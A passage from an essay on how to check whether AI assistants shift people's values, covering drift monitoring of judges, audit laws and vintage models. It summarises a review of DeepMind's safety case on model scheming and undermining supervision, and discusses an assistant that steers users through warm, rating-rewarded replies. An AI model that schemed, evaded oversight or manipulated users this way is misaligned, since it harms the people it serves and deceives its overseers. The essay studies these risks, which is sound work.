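where λ is the size of her bet, which she chooses using only the earlier anchors. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, and swaps q₀ and g. If the judge has not changed, every bet is fair and the average multiplier is exactly 1. By a theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, such a gambler has at most a one in 100 chance of *ever* reaching 100 units. With five scoring scales and two directions there are ten gamblers, so the chance that any of them raises a false alarm is at most 10 percent, however long the company keeps watching.

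For example, suppose q₀ is 0.5 and a new version of the judge scores everything 0.1 lower. The average gap falls to 0.45, and a bet of λ = 1 earns 5 percent per anchor. If every gap equaled that average, the gambler's wealth would pass 100 units at the 95th anchor.

According to Li, companies usually run an ordinary significance test on the latest gaps each time a new gap comes in. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, and these chances add up. In Li's main experiment, this practice raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the runs where nothing had changed, compared with 3 percent for the betting method.

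A similar betting process monitors the product, and a rule combines its alarm with the anchor alarm. If neither sounds, the verdict is "none". The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm sounds alone, before the product alarm, or within W items after it. If the product alarm sounds first and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within W items, the verdict is "system", meaning the product. The wait is necessary because a judge that has become harsher also lowers the product's scores, which can set off the product alarm first.

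Li tested the method on two sets of human-rated texts, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, and the judge changed at item 300. In one test, Li replaced the judge with a different version of the same company's model, which was slightly more lenient on most scales. In the other, Li kept the same model but told it to score more strictly.

| Change in the judge | Anchors | W | Correct, assistant answers | Correct, summaries |
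|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 50, one every 20 items | 50 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| New version | 200, one every 5 items | 50 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions | 200, one every 5 items | 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter instructions | 200, one every 5 items | 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Li's method never blamed the product for the version change, but this is weak evidence that it attributes changes correctly. As Li acknowledges, the product alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge was unlikely to set it off. The stricter instructions are a better test of attribution. In half of those 120 runs the product had also got worse, but Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict, reasoning that nobody should trust a changed judge's view of the product. A verdict of "judge" therefore doesn't rule out a decline in the product.

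Too few anchors can be worse than none. In another test, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used only 50 anchors, one every 20 items. The method then attributed the lower scores to the product in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

### From automated judges to a hospital panel

Li's method monitors automated judges of AI products. Extending it to people who certify value changes is an inference from the method's logic, and nobody has shown that it works. People may be harder to monitor this way because they remember files they have seen before and their judgment varies from day to day.

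They also judge far fewer cases. If the hospital panel hears 40 cases a year and re-reads one old file for every five of them, it re-reads eight a year and would take almost twelve years to get through the 95 anchors in the example above. If fifty hospitals pooled their results, they would re-read 400 a year and reach 95 in about three months. Pooling works best for the problem we are worried about, where one assistant shifts every panel the same way, because those shifts add up while shifts peculiar to each panel tend to cancel out.

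The test doesn't require accurate human scores. The average gap today minus q₀ is half the average change in the judge's own scores for the anchors, because h appears in both averages and cancels. Good human scores can make the gaps less noisy and so speed up the alarm, but it would sound eventually even if every human score had been wrong. The hospital therefore doesn't have to certify its old verdicts before using the files to detect drift. For the same reason, an alarm is no evidence that the old verdicts were right.

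The test can also miss a change that matters. If the panel became more lenient about slow steering and equally stricter about nagging, its average would stay the same. Li pools the anchors across topics and accepts that this makes a change confined to one topic harder to detect. Suppose the panel has shifted by 0.1, but only on cases about family duty, which make up a tenth of the old files. The average shift is then 0.01, and with the same bet size the alarm needs about 920 anchors. Ruth's family would want a separate set of files about duty to parents.

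### Unchanged chatbots and harsher voters

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) applied the same logic to human judges on a large scale. They studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models, and vote that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. Many of the models are fixed versions, which their makers never alter. Between May 2023 and August 2024, visitors cast 1,260,967 votes on pairs of these fixed versions.

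The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Visitors judged fourteen pairs often in mid-2023 and again in 2024, and the share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

Their preferences between models were much steadier. Among visitors who picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by assuming that a visitor rejects both answers if even the better one falls below her threshold. Suppose two answers deserve 5 and 6 out of 10. If her threshold is 4, she votes for the second answer. If it is 7, she votes that both are bad, though she still thinks the second is better. But the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months of the data, when there were few votes, and levelled off only from December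 2023.

Chen and colleagues tested whether harder prompts, a redesigned website or a different crowd of voters could explain the rise. The share still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy prompts in English, and by 2.30 points when they compared the same voter's votes on the same pair more than a month apart. They identified repeat voters by internet address, which several people may share. Newcomers were also harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. These checks make it likely that the judges changed, but nobody can confirm this by reading the prompts and answers, because the records don't include them.

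They then removed most of the drift. For each of eighteen models with many votes, they used pairs without that model to estimate the monthly shift, then subtracted that shift from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without the correction, someone tracking the models one at a time would have concluded that seventeen of the eighteen had got worse.

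Voting on a chatbot's answers is very different from judging whether a daughter's values changed fairly, and the voters became stricter, whereas Ruth's brother fears that the panel has become too lenient. But the study shows that a very large group of judges can shift in the same direction within fifteen months, and that unchanged items can reveal the shift even when there is no unaffected judge for comparison.

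A panel could also separate thresholds from rankings by keeping pairs of old files and asking, for each pair, both whether the changes were acceptable and which person the assistant steered more. The sceptic suggested that Ruth's husband may no longer be able to tell steering from reflection, or may be able to but no longer mind. The panel's answers would help to distinguish these possibilities. If panel members now approve both files but still pick out the steered person, their standard for what is acceptable has changed. If they pick the wrong person half the time, they can no longer tell steering from reflection.

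### One research idea, rated twice

A much smaller study shows how many repeated items such a check needs. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in their own fields on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, a researcher rated six ideas from an AI system and one written by people. The human idea was the same both times, but nobody told the researchers it would be repeated.

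The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. This could easily be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01. There is firmer evidence that individual researchers were inconsistent. The correlation between their two ratings of the same idea was only 0.59, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one researcher's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that the person's opinion had changed. The weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

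Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues tuned their AI system to the first set of ratings, and the ideas it then selected scored 0.29 points higher. After they subtracted each researcher's change on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16. They conclude that tuning to one snapshot of human judgment produces only temporary gains. That conclusion is too strong, because the rise they subtracted was uncertain. After the correction, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45.

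If Ruth's friend wants to know whether she herself has changed over the year, rating one old case again is not enough. If she rates it 5 in January and 7 in December, the difference may be ordinary inconsistency. If she is as consistent as the researchers and her errors on different cases are independent, using sixteen old cases would lower the smallest average change she could trust from about 4.4 points to 1.1.

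### What an anchor cannot decide

A panel with enough old files can detect that its verdicts have changed and tell whether the change came from the panel or from the cases. It still has to decide whether the old or the new verdicts are better, because the files can't show that.

A hospital in 1955 might have judged that most married women who came to want paid work had been badly influenced by magazines. A panel today would call nearly all of those changes legitimate. If the hospital had stored its verdicts as a reference, the anchor alarm would go off, correctly indicating that the judges had changed, but few people would want the old verdicts back. If a panel in 2040 approved nearly every case in which an AI assistant had slowly taught someone to regard duty as guilt, the alarm would go off in the same way, and the figures might be identical. Calling one of these changes progress and the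 other corruption requires an argument about women's work and about steering by AI, and the people who assess that argument will have lived through the changes.

The alarm at least gives the panel a reason to discuss its standards, which it might never do if it had drifted without noticing. With the old files in front of them, members can be asked why they would now decide the Hughes case differently, and others can examine their explanations. A member might point to a fact about care homes that nobody knew in 2024, or they might all be able to say only that the old verdict now seems harsh.

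The anchors can show that the change was in the judges, but not what caused it. Models on Chatbot Arena improved at an almost constant rate, so Chen and colleagues could not separate the effect of exposure to better AI from that of anything else that grew steadily over the same months. A hospital that found drift in its panel would have the same trouble showing that the assistant caused it.

### Do old verdicts fit new situations?

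A deeper objection is that a frozen standard goes wrong simply because it doesn't change. Spizzirri (2026) makes this case in *The Specification Trap* against building AI systems to follow any fixed statement of human values, whether a list of principles or a formula learned from people's choices. The argument combines three problems. Records of what people chose do not establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and loyalty conflict, and there may be no common scale for weighing them. A powerful AI system also changes the world in which people use their moral words, so those words come to cover situations nobody had in mind.

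Spizzirri's example of consent is close to Ruth's case. Designers train an assistant to respect consent, by which they mean that the user says yes. Later the assistant becomes part of users' lives and wins their trust, and they say yes to things they would have refused without that relationship. "Consent" could now mean either explicit approval or a choice free from manipulation. The designers' standard doesn't distinguish between them, because nobody needed the distinction when the designers wrote it.

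Old files on undue influence might fail in the same way. Those from 2015 would cover relatives seeking an inheritance, salesmen and sects. None would involve a listener who is available every evening, never loses its temper, and talks to half the neighbourhood. If the panel looks for the closest match to Ruth's assistant, it may find a case about a kind aunt who was judged to have done nothing wrong.

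The obvious remedy is to update the files. Li recommends having people relabel the anchors periodically, because a disagreement between a judge and an old label may only mean that the standard has changed. Spizzirri replies to such proposals that updating "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Certifiers face a further difficulty, because the assistant may have influenced the people who write the new labels. The hospital's old files fit new cases less and less well, but replacing them can let in the influence it wanted to keep out.

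The best reply to Spizzirri is that a hospital can use the old files to measure how far it has moved from 2015 without trying to return there. His argument is strong against systems that *aim* at a fixed standard. An assistant trained to produce transcripts that the 2015 panel would have approved would probably learn to please that panel without being fair to Ruth. A rule that the panel must always decide as its predecessors did would be just as bad, because it would cause lock-in. But Spizzirri allows that a closed standard is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor from outside, and old files used only for measurement are arguably such a tool.

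The hospital can keep all its old files and add new ones each year, with the date of every verdict. Chen and colleagues recommend something similar for rating websites. They point out that not all drift is an error, since users' needs may really have grown, and they suggest publishing a score by the fixed standard next to a score by the current one. The hospital could report that today's panel approves of Ruth's change and that the 2024 panel probably would not have.

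Keeping the original files also guards against drift that builds up in small steps. Suppose each year's panel renews the reference set and approves two more files per hundred than the panel before it. No single renewal looks alarming, but after ten years the difference is twenty per hundred, and only a comparison with the first set will reveal it.

This answers Spizzirri better on detection than on judgment. As the words change meaning, a difference between 2024 and 2040 becomes harder to interpret, and eventually the old files may have too little to do with current cases for the comparison to be useful. How long that takes is unknown. It may take decades for a question like whether someone lied to Ruth, but only a few years for one like whether a machine's sympathy pressured her.

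### Judges who have stayed away from AI

Unlike a file, a living judge can consider a new situation. If the hospital also had a jury of people who had never used an AI assistant, it could show them Ruth's case directly. The jury would also show how much judges drift for reasons other than AI, which would help with the question Chen and colleagues had to leave open.

Suppose the approval rate for the old files has risen from 60 to 75 percent among ordinary panels and from 60 to 66 percent in the unexposed jury. The jury's six-point rise happened without any direct use of AI. If the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, the other nine points of the panels' rise are a reasonable estimate of the effect of direct use.

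A brief search found no published proposal or test of shielded juries or unexposed comparison groups as a reference for values, but the difficulties are fairly easy to foresee. People who avoid AI may do so because they distrust it, and would be harder on Ruth's assistant for reasons unrelated to her case. A hospital could reduce this problem by recruiting ordinary users and choosing at random which of them must give up AI for six months, but they would still keep whatever AI had already taught them. AI would also influence the jurors through other people, as it did Ruth's son, so the comparison would understate AI's effect, as a no-AI baseline can.

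To judge Ruth's case properly, the jury must read a year of patient, sympathetic argument for putting her own life first. If those conversations could change Ruth, they might also change a juror who reads them in a week. Someone could summarise them, but then the jury would depend on whoever wrote the summary. A juror who has never talked to an assistant also may not recognise its habits, and might mistake routine politeness for flattery or miss gradual persuasion that an experienced user would spot.

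Shielding judges from one another is more practical. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports that automated judges rated the same answer differently once they could see the surrounding discussion among other AI systems. It recommends stating what each judge saw and treating disagreement within a panel as information. The experiment tested machines, but the paper cites similar results for people who see an earlier rating. A hospital could easily have each panel member record a verdict before seeing any other opinion, including an assistant's summary of the file. This would prevent some new influence at the time of judgment, though it would not undo a year of earlier influence.

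The same paper warns that as automated judges replace human ones, people may stop collecting the human ratings that could serve as reference points. This is a good reason to start storing verdicts early. A hospital in 2040 may not need the judgments of people who had hardly used AI in 2026, but if it does, it can't go back and collect them.

### Models that have read only old text

Books and newspapers from before AI are the largest frozen reference we have, and language models offer a way to put new questions to them. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a "vintage" language model, one trained only on historical text. It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a smaller one, TypewriterLM, with an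 earlier cut-off. No AI assistant influenced the people who wrote those texts. Such a model seems to combine the advantages of a frozen reference and a shielded judge, since it stays the same and can still respond to new cases.

Modern influence can enter a model even when the books it is trained on are all old. *A Language Model from 1913* warns that the usual training methods would bring in the perspectives that the cut-off should exclude. talkie-lm's model page, *talkie 13b*, explains that the project used another language model as a judge when it trained the chat version to follow instructions better. The base version has had no such training, but it is less suited to conversation. So the version that Ruth's brother could most easily question is also the one that another language model helped to shape.

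It is also unclear how well these models represent the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions, most of them with answers taken from texts of 1831 to 1930. One part checks whether a model assigns the highest probability to the genuine answer rather than to wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions that ask for a passage from a particular social viewpoint, the base version of talkie favoured the genuine answer only 24.9 percent of the time. A twin with the same design, trained on modern web text, did so 13.6 percent of the time, so training on old text clearly helps.

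When models had to write their own answers, those trained on old text could not compete with commercial ones. That result depends partly on Claude, a modern AI model that Underwood and colleagues used to judge whether an answer's content suited its period. As a check, they had six people rank pairs of answers. Even so, a hospital certifying its vintage model this way would be relying on the kind of judge it was trying to avoid. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model they tested yet represents the past in a fully persuasive way.

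*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interacting with a vintage model changes people's moral opinions. The 240 participants guessed whether a model would call various morally disputed situations good, bad or neither. Some played with talkie, the vintage model, and others with a current commercial model. Those who played with talkie became less inclined to think that people were more moral in the past. Yakura and colleagues note that talking with such a model does not establish what people of the time believed. Their experiment measured an effect on people today and did not use the model as a standard for anyone's values. The result suggests a risk for certifiers, since consulting a vintage model may change a panel's own opinions.

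Even a perfectly faithful model would reflect the views of 1930. Its output would probably favor Ruth's brother, because much of what people then wrote about daughters assumed that they would care for their parents at home. From this the panel would learn that Ruth's December view departs from an old one, which the panel already knew. Text from the years just before AI assistants became common would be closer to Ruth's world and still largely free of their influence.

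But no period has a single view. One question in *Chronologic* is how important the British politician Macaulay was to Western education in India. An Indian nationalist historian of 1922 gave much of the credit to Indians, while a government commission of 1882 gave it to Macaulay, so the test has to specify whose view to give. In writing from the 2010s, some people think a good daughter keeps her parents at home, and others think she may choose a care home with a clear conscience. Someone would have to tell the model which group to speak for, and Ruth's brother and her best friend would give it different instructions.

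## The view that independent audit can check value change

Ruth's brother and her best friend might agree to let outsiders examine the assistant instead. An auditor could look at how the company trained it, what it said to Ruth, and what it says to other people looking after their parents. The auditor would not have to take Ruth's word for anything, or guess what she would have decided without the assistant.

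Defenders of audit begin by ruling out the company as the judge. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) compare an AI company that evaluates its own product to a firm that audits its own accounts or a drug maker that approves its own drugs. They grant that companies' self-evaluations are often careful and open, but outsiders have little reason to rely on them. Ruth's case adds another difficulty, because if the company trains its assistant on users' ratings, evidence that the assistant steers people would count against how the company makes its product.

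A separate body would need its own money, the right to see training records and transcripts, and the power to make the company act. It might then discover that training had rewarded the assistant whenever a tired user ended the evening feeling relieved. Ruth's family could never find that out, but an auditor could, even one who had come to share the assistant's view of a daughter's duty, because reading a training record or counting how often the assistant praised one answer doesn't depend on that view. This is the best reply to the sceptic from defenders of audit, but it is weaker once the auditor has to decide whether the praise amounted to undue influence.

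### Four kinds of independence

An auditor is financially independent if it neither gains nor loses money from its findings. It is organisationally independent if the developer can't direct its work, limit what it sees or dismiss it for an unwelcome finding. Its tools are independent if its methods and software don't rely on the AI system under audit or on similar systems. Its judgment is independent if no such system has shaped the auditors' sense of what counts as steering.

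An auditor can be independent in some of these ways but not others. Suppose a regulator picks a firm to audit Ruth's assistant and pays it from a levy on the whole industry. The firm owns no shares in the company and takes no orders from it, so it is independent in money and organisation. But it may not be independent in any other way, because it sorts the transcripts with the company's own model and its staff have used the assistant every day for two years.

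Independence in tools is hard to achieve because no team can read the conversations of a million users, and auditors will want an AI model to help. Goldfarb and colleagues propose a careful way to build one. They interview experts about their reasoning, turn the answers into written standards, and have other experts label examples by those standards. Then they adjust an automated judge until it reproduces the labels.

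They tested the method on AI reporting of the news. Experts rating whether answers were neutral agreed with each other at 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge scored 0.86 out of 1 against the experts' consensus, on a different measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. On the quality of sources, a leading model without this calibration agreed with the experts far less than the calibrated judge did, and rewording its instructions did not close the gap. All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, whose method this is. Neutrality in the news is also probably easier to define than fairness in a year of private conversation. Still, the uncalibrated model's weaker agreement with experts is a good reason not to ask an off-the-shelf model whether Ruth's assistant steered her.

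A judge that learns from experts will also learn their blind spots. Suppose the assistant slowly steers people in 2,000 of 100,000 conversations, and the auditors' tool classes all 2,000 as honest reflection. If the auditors read a random 200 of the conversations the tool passed, they should expect to find about four cases of steering, with a 98 percent chance of at least one. So a modest check by hand would expose the tool's failure, provided the auditors can recognise slow steering. If they can't, they will pass all 200 and conclude that the tool works.

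Experience may not help auditors much. Goldfarb and colleagues rely on a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is sound when the subject has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Unlike a doctor, who often learns whether the patient had the disease, an auditor who decides that a user reached her view fairly may never learn if that decision was wrong. After a hundred such cases, the auditor may be more confident but no more accurate.

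### What the American laws require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first law in the United States to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audit requirement begins in 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. California and New York had already required reporting and disclosure, but not audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

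The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient, since the developer may hire a different one. If the work could last ten years, a harsh first report could lose the auditor nine years of fees.

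The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The public gets a summary and a redacted report. Capitol News Illinois reports that only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. It also reports that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, one of the developers that auditors are likely to examine. Others, including a state agency and an advocacy group, had also raised concerns, so these changes aren't evidence that Anthropic designed its own audit.

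Ruth's case falls outside the audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements for managing and reporting catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. An assistant could change a million people's idea of what daughters owe without injuring anyone or damaging any property. The Act treats deception by a model as a safety incident only when the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

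California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without obliging anyone to hire them. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. The organisation being assessed may pay the auditor market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result, and the organisation may not control the auditor's conclusions. Under the second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may audit AI systems for compliance with California law, starting in 2029. They may not negotiate for a job with the developer during an audit, or assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for the audited work at the developer in the past 12 months.

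| | Illinois Act | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | Whoever seeks the assessment; the assessed party may pay | Whoever seeks the audit; the audited party may pay |
| What does the auditor examine? | Compliance with duties on catastrophic risk | Risks of an AI system, by methods the auditor proposes and the agency reviews | Controls needed to comply with state law |
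| Are effects on users' values in scope? | No | Possibly, if an auditor offers to assess them | Only if a state law requires controls on them |
| Must auditors disclose their own use of AI? | Not by name, but the report must describe its methods | Not by name, but applicants must list their technologies and methods | Not by name, but they must explain why their methods are reliable |

SB 813 offers the best opportunity to audit value influence, because it doesn't limit "risks" to catastrophes. An auditor could propose a way to measure how assistants change people's views on family duty, and the agency could accept that method as grounds for designation. But the developer would have to volunteer for the audit. An earlier version would have gone further by creating a commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection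 Committee. The final law has the agency convene working groups on standards, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

None of these audit rules forbids an auditor to use a developer's model to judge that same model. AB 1405 comes closest. According to the text at CalMatters, it bars auditors from evaluating their own work, and from taking on an audit if any "interest or relationship" would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A regulator might argue that heavy reliance on the developer's model is such a relationship, but the wording seems meant for business ties. The law also requires auditors to report gaps in their evidence and access, so Ruth's family would at least learn what nobody had examined.

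In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to admit embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. A voluntary White House accord on the oversight of AI companies came the same month. An embedded evaluator could watch decisions about training that a yearly visitor would only hear about. But someone who works among the developer's staff every day will probably use their software and pick up their assumptions, so better access may make the evaluator's tools and judgment less independent. Much depends on who selects and pays the evaluators, and on whether they may publish what they find. The companies could also withdraw from a voluntary arrangement if its findings became awkward. Any of these arrangements would matter to Ruth only if it covered assistants' effects on their users' values.

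### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

The audit duties in these laws have not yet begun, but a review from April 2026 gives some idea of what outsiders can find. Google DeepMind had published a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. It said a model would need both the stealth of a very skilled human and a good awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini fell short.

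*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. Six reviewers, from a group of organisations outside Google that included City St George's, University of London, each worked on it roughly a day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on their draft. Otherwise, they worked from what DeepMind had published.

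The reviewers praised the argument's clarity but found serious gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition. It also had not made clear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers doubted, too, that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, although nobody had hidden anything. The update was a routine change sent through a trusted channel, and the ordinary checks failed.

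The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked great stealth on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. The company behind Ruth's assistant might publish a case that the assistant does not steer people on family matters, based on 500 test conversations of ten messages each. By the same reasoning, this would be fair evidence about short conversations but poor evidence about a year of evening conversations. The reviewers would also want to know what the company meant by "steer".

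The reviewers also raise a more general objection. If a company uses AI to help build and check the systems that oversee AI, the oversight may contain the faults it is meant to catch, and checking the checkers raises the same problem again. The reviewers have in mind both a model that undermines its own supervision and staff who gradually stop understanding work they have handed over. The regress of certifiers has the same form, with judges of value change in place of safety systems. Oversight could fail in this way, but the objection does not show that DeepMind's has. The reviewers rated the plausibility of a model deliberately undermining its supervision as low to moderate, though rising.

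Barrett and colleagues' own review had strong organisational independence because DeepMind had little say in it, but this limited their access. They could not see DeepMind's internal risk analyses, if those exist. On tools, they state that any use of generative AI followed ethical guidelines and that they vetted the work, but they don't specify which systems, if any, they used or for what. On judgment, they read the safety case separately before discussing it, which guards against influence from one another but not from any assistant they had all used beforehand. They warn that people who oversee AI tend to trust its output too readily and that the output can manipulate them.

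### Can a vote settle it?

Auditors can find out what an assistant did, but somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. One suggestion is that the public should. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the related question of who should choose the rules that AI systems follow. Reasonable people disagree about values, and about whether there is a correct answer, so nobody can defend the rules by proving them right. If everyone affected has a say, the rules may have a political justification instead. For example, a citizens' assembly might decide that an assistant may argue with users about family duty but may not flatter them for agreeing.

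Some defenders of this approach also hope that a crowd will judge better than experts. They appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies when voters are more often right than wrong and err independently. If each of 101 voters has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, and a larger electorate is right even more often. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters seldom meet these conditions, although weaker versions of the theorem exist. The theorem also assumes there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that made voting attractive.

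The theorem's independence condition excludes common influence. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a widely used assistant has misled the public on some question, lowering each voter's chance of being right to 40 percent. If this has happened, the majority of the 101 is right about 2 percent of the time, which brings its overall accuracy to 79 percent. Even millions of voters would raise that overall figure to at most 80 percent.

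A vote may have authority even if it isn't especially wise. Steingrüber and Baum think the more promising argument for democratic choice is that it prevents some people from illegitimately coercing others through the design of AI. They add that defenders of this argument still have to show that such design can coerce people, that the coercion would be illegitimate, and that voting would prevent it while expert rule could not. But if assistants had led most voters to regard sympathetic steering as harmless, a vote to permit it would, by Williams's critical theory principle, give the companies that make those assistants only doubtful authority.

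Newspapers, churches and political parties have shaped every electorate, and we still hold elections. The losing side accepts a result partly because it can campaign to reverse it. So a vote can reasonably settle what companies may do next year, even if nobody can certify the opinions behind it. But a vote can't establish whether the assistant steered Ruth last year. If the assistant told her false stories, even the whole town's approval would not make her change of values legitimate.

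The public's authority is therefore better suited to setting rules for auditors than to judging individual cases. That authority will also be stronger if people choose the rules before most of them have grown used to the systems, and can vote on the rules again later. Steingrüber and Baum favour mixing expert judgment with public participation, along with safeguards against a monopoly in AI. Such safeguards would also help because voters who use several assistants are less likely to make the same mistakes, if those assistants really differ.

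### What an audit of influence would measure

An auditor of Ruth's assistant would first want to know how much it changes people's views about caring for parents. The best way to find out is a randomised trial. Several hundred volunteers with ageing parents would record their views, and then a random selection of them would use the assistant for six months. If 30 percent of people without the assistant would choose a care home, compared with 45 percent of those with it, the auditor would need about 160 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 30 to 35 percent would take about 1,400 in each. The auditor should assign whole households together, since otherwise a husband's assistant could influence a wife in the comparison group. A further group could use a version that the company had not trained on users' ratings, to test whether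 that training caused the change.

The trial would measure how far people moved, but honest argument moves people too, so the auditor also has to examine how the assistant moved them. The auditor could write pairs of imaginary users who are alike except that one leans towards keeping her parents at home and the other towards a care home. Suppose the assistant raises doubts in 60 percent of its conversations with the first and 20 percent with the second. It is then pushing people towards care homes, unless the facts in the script justify the difference. If it raises doubts in only 5 percent of conversations with either, it is instead strengthening whatever the user already thinks, which is also a fault. A simple average would hide this, because people would move in both directions.

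Invented users won't reproduce a year like Ruth's, so the auditor would also need real transcripts from people who agree to share them. It should check whether the assistant responds more warmly to some answers than to others, and whether that changes over the months. It could give these people the tests proposed for Ruth, including a break from the assistant. It also needs to see what the company rewarded in training and how often it updated the model, since a finding about January's version may not apply to June's. The auditor could also keep old transcripts as fixed references to check its own staff for drift.

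Suppose the auditor does all this and then, with Ruth's permission, reads her transcripts. She called her feelings about her parents "guilt" on 50 evenings and "duty" on another 50. The assistant replied warmly on 40 of the "guilt" evenings and 10 of the "duty" evenings, and the same pattern appears across thousands of users. The company's records show that warm replies to guilt got high ratings. People who disagree completely about care homes could check the count, and none of these findings depends on Ruth's memory or her brother's suspicions.

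They could still disagree about what the difference means. Perhaps Ruth sounded more distressed on the evenings when she said "guilt", and any kind listener would have been warmer then. The auditor can test part of this by comparing evenings when she seemed equally upset, though someone has to judge how upset she was. If the difference remains, the hospital ethics panel must decide whether forty warm replies were enough to make her change of values illegitimate, which requires the judgment that the audit was partly meant to replace. The company could train the assistant to respond to both words alike without waiting for the panel's decision.

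## Evidence on how far AI moves judgment and whether people notice

To decide whether forty warm replies made Ruth's change of values illegitimate, it would help the panel to know how such replies usually affect people. The sceptic's case is strongest if AI systems change people deeply and without their noticing. If the changes are shallow, or people can detect them when they look, Ruth has more reason to trust her own reflection. Researchers have begun to test how deep the changes go and whether people notice them, but mostly with opinions about policies and verdicts on particular cases. They have much less evidence about lasting values like Ruth's sense of duty.

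### One week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), the largest study, analyzed a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic. The study calls a value judgment distorted if it is inauthentic to the person's own values. Because transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, the study mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, meaning that the user handed moral judgments over to Claude. In a mild case, the user sometimes asks for Claude's opinion but still judges for herself. In a moderate case, she regularly asks things like "tell me if I'm a good person", and in a severe case, she systematically relies on Claude to tell right from wrong.

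According to Anthropic's summary of the results, about one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential to distort value judgments, one in 210 had moderate potential, and one in 70 had mild potential. The risk was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 percent of which had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users typically asked Claude whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and accepted the verdict with little argument. Anthropic concludes that these people gave up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude went along with it. This may be true of each conversation, but a user might ask for verdicts because the answers she got in earlier conversations led her to want them.

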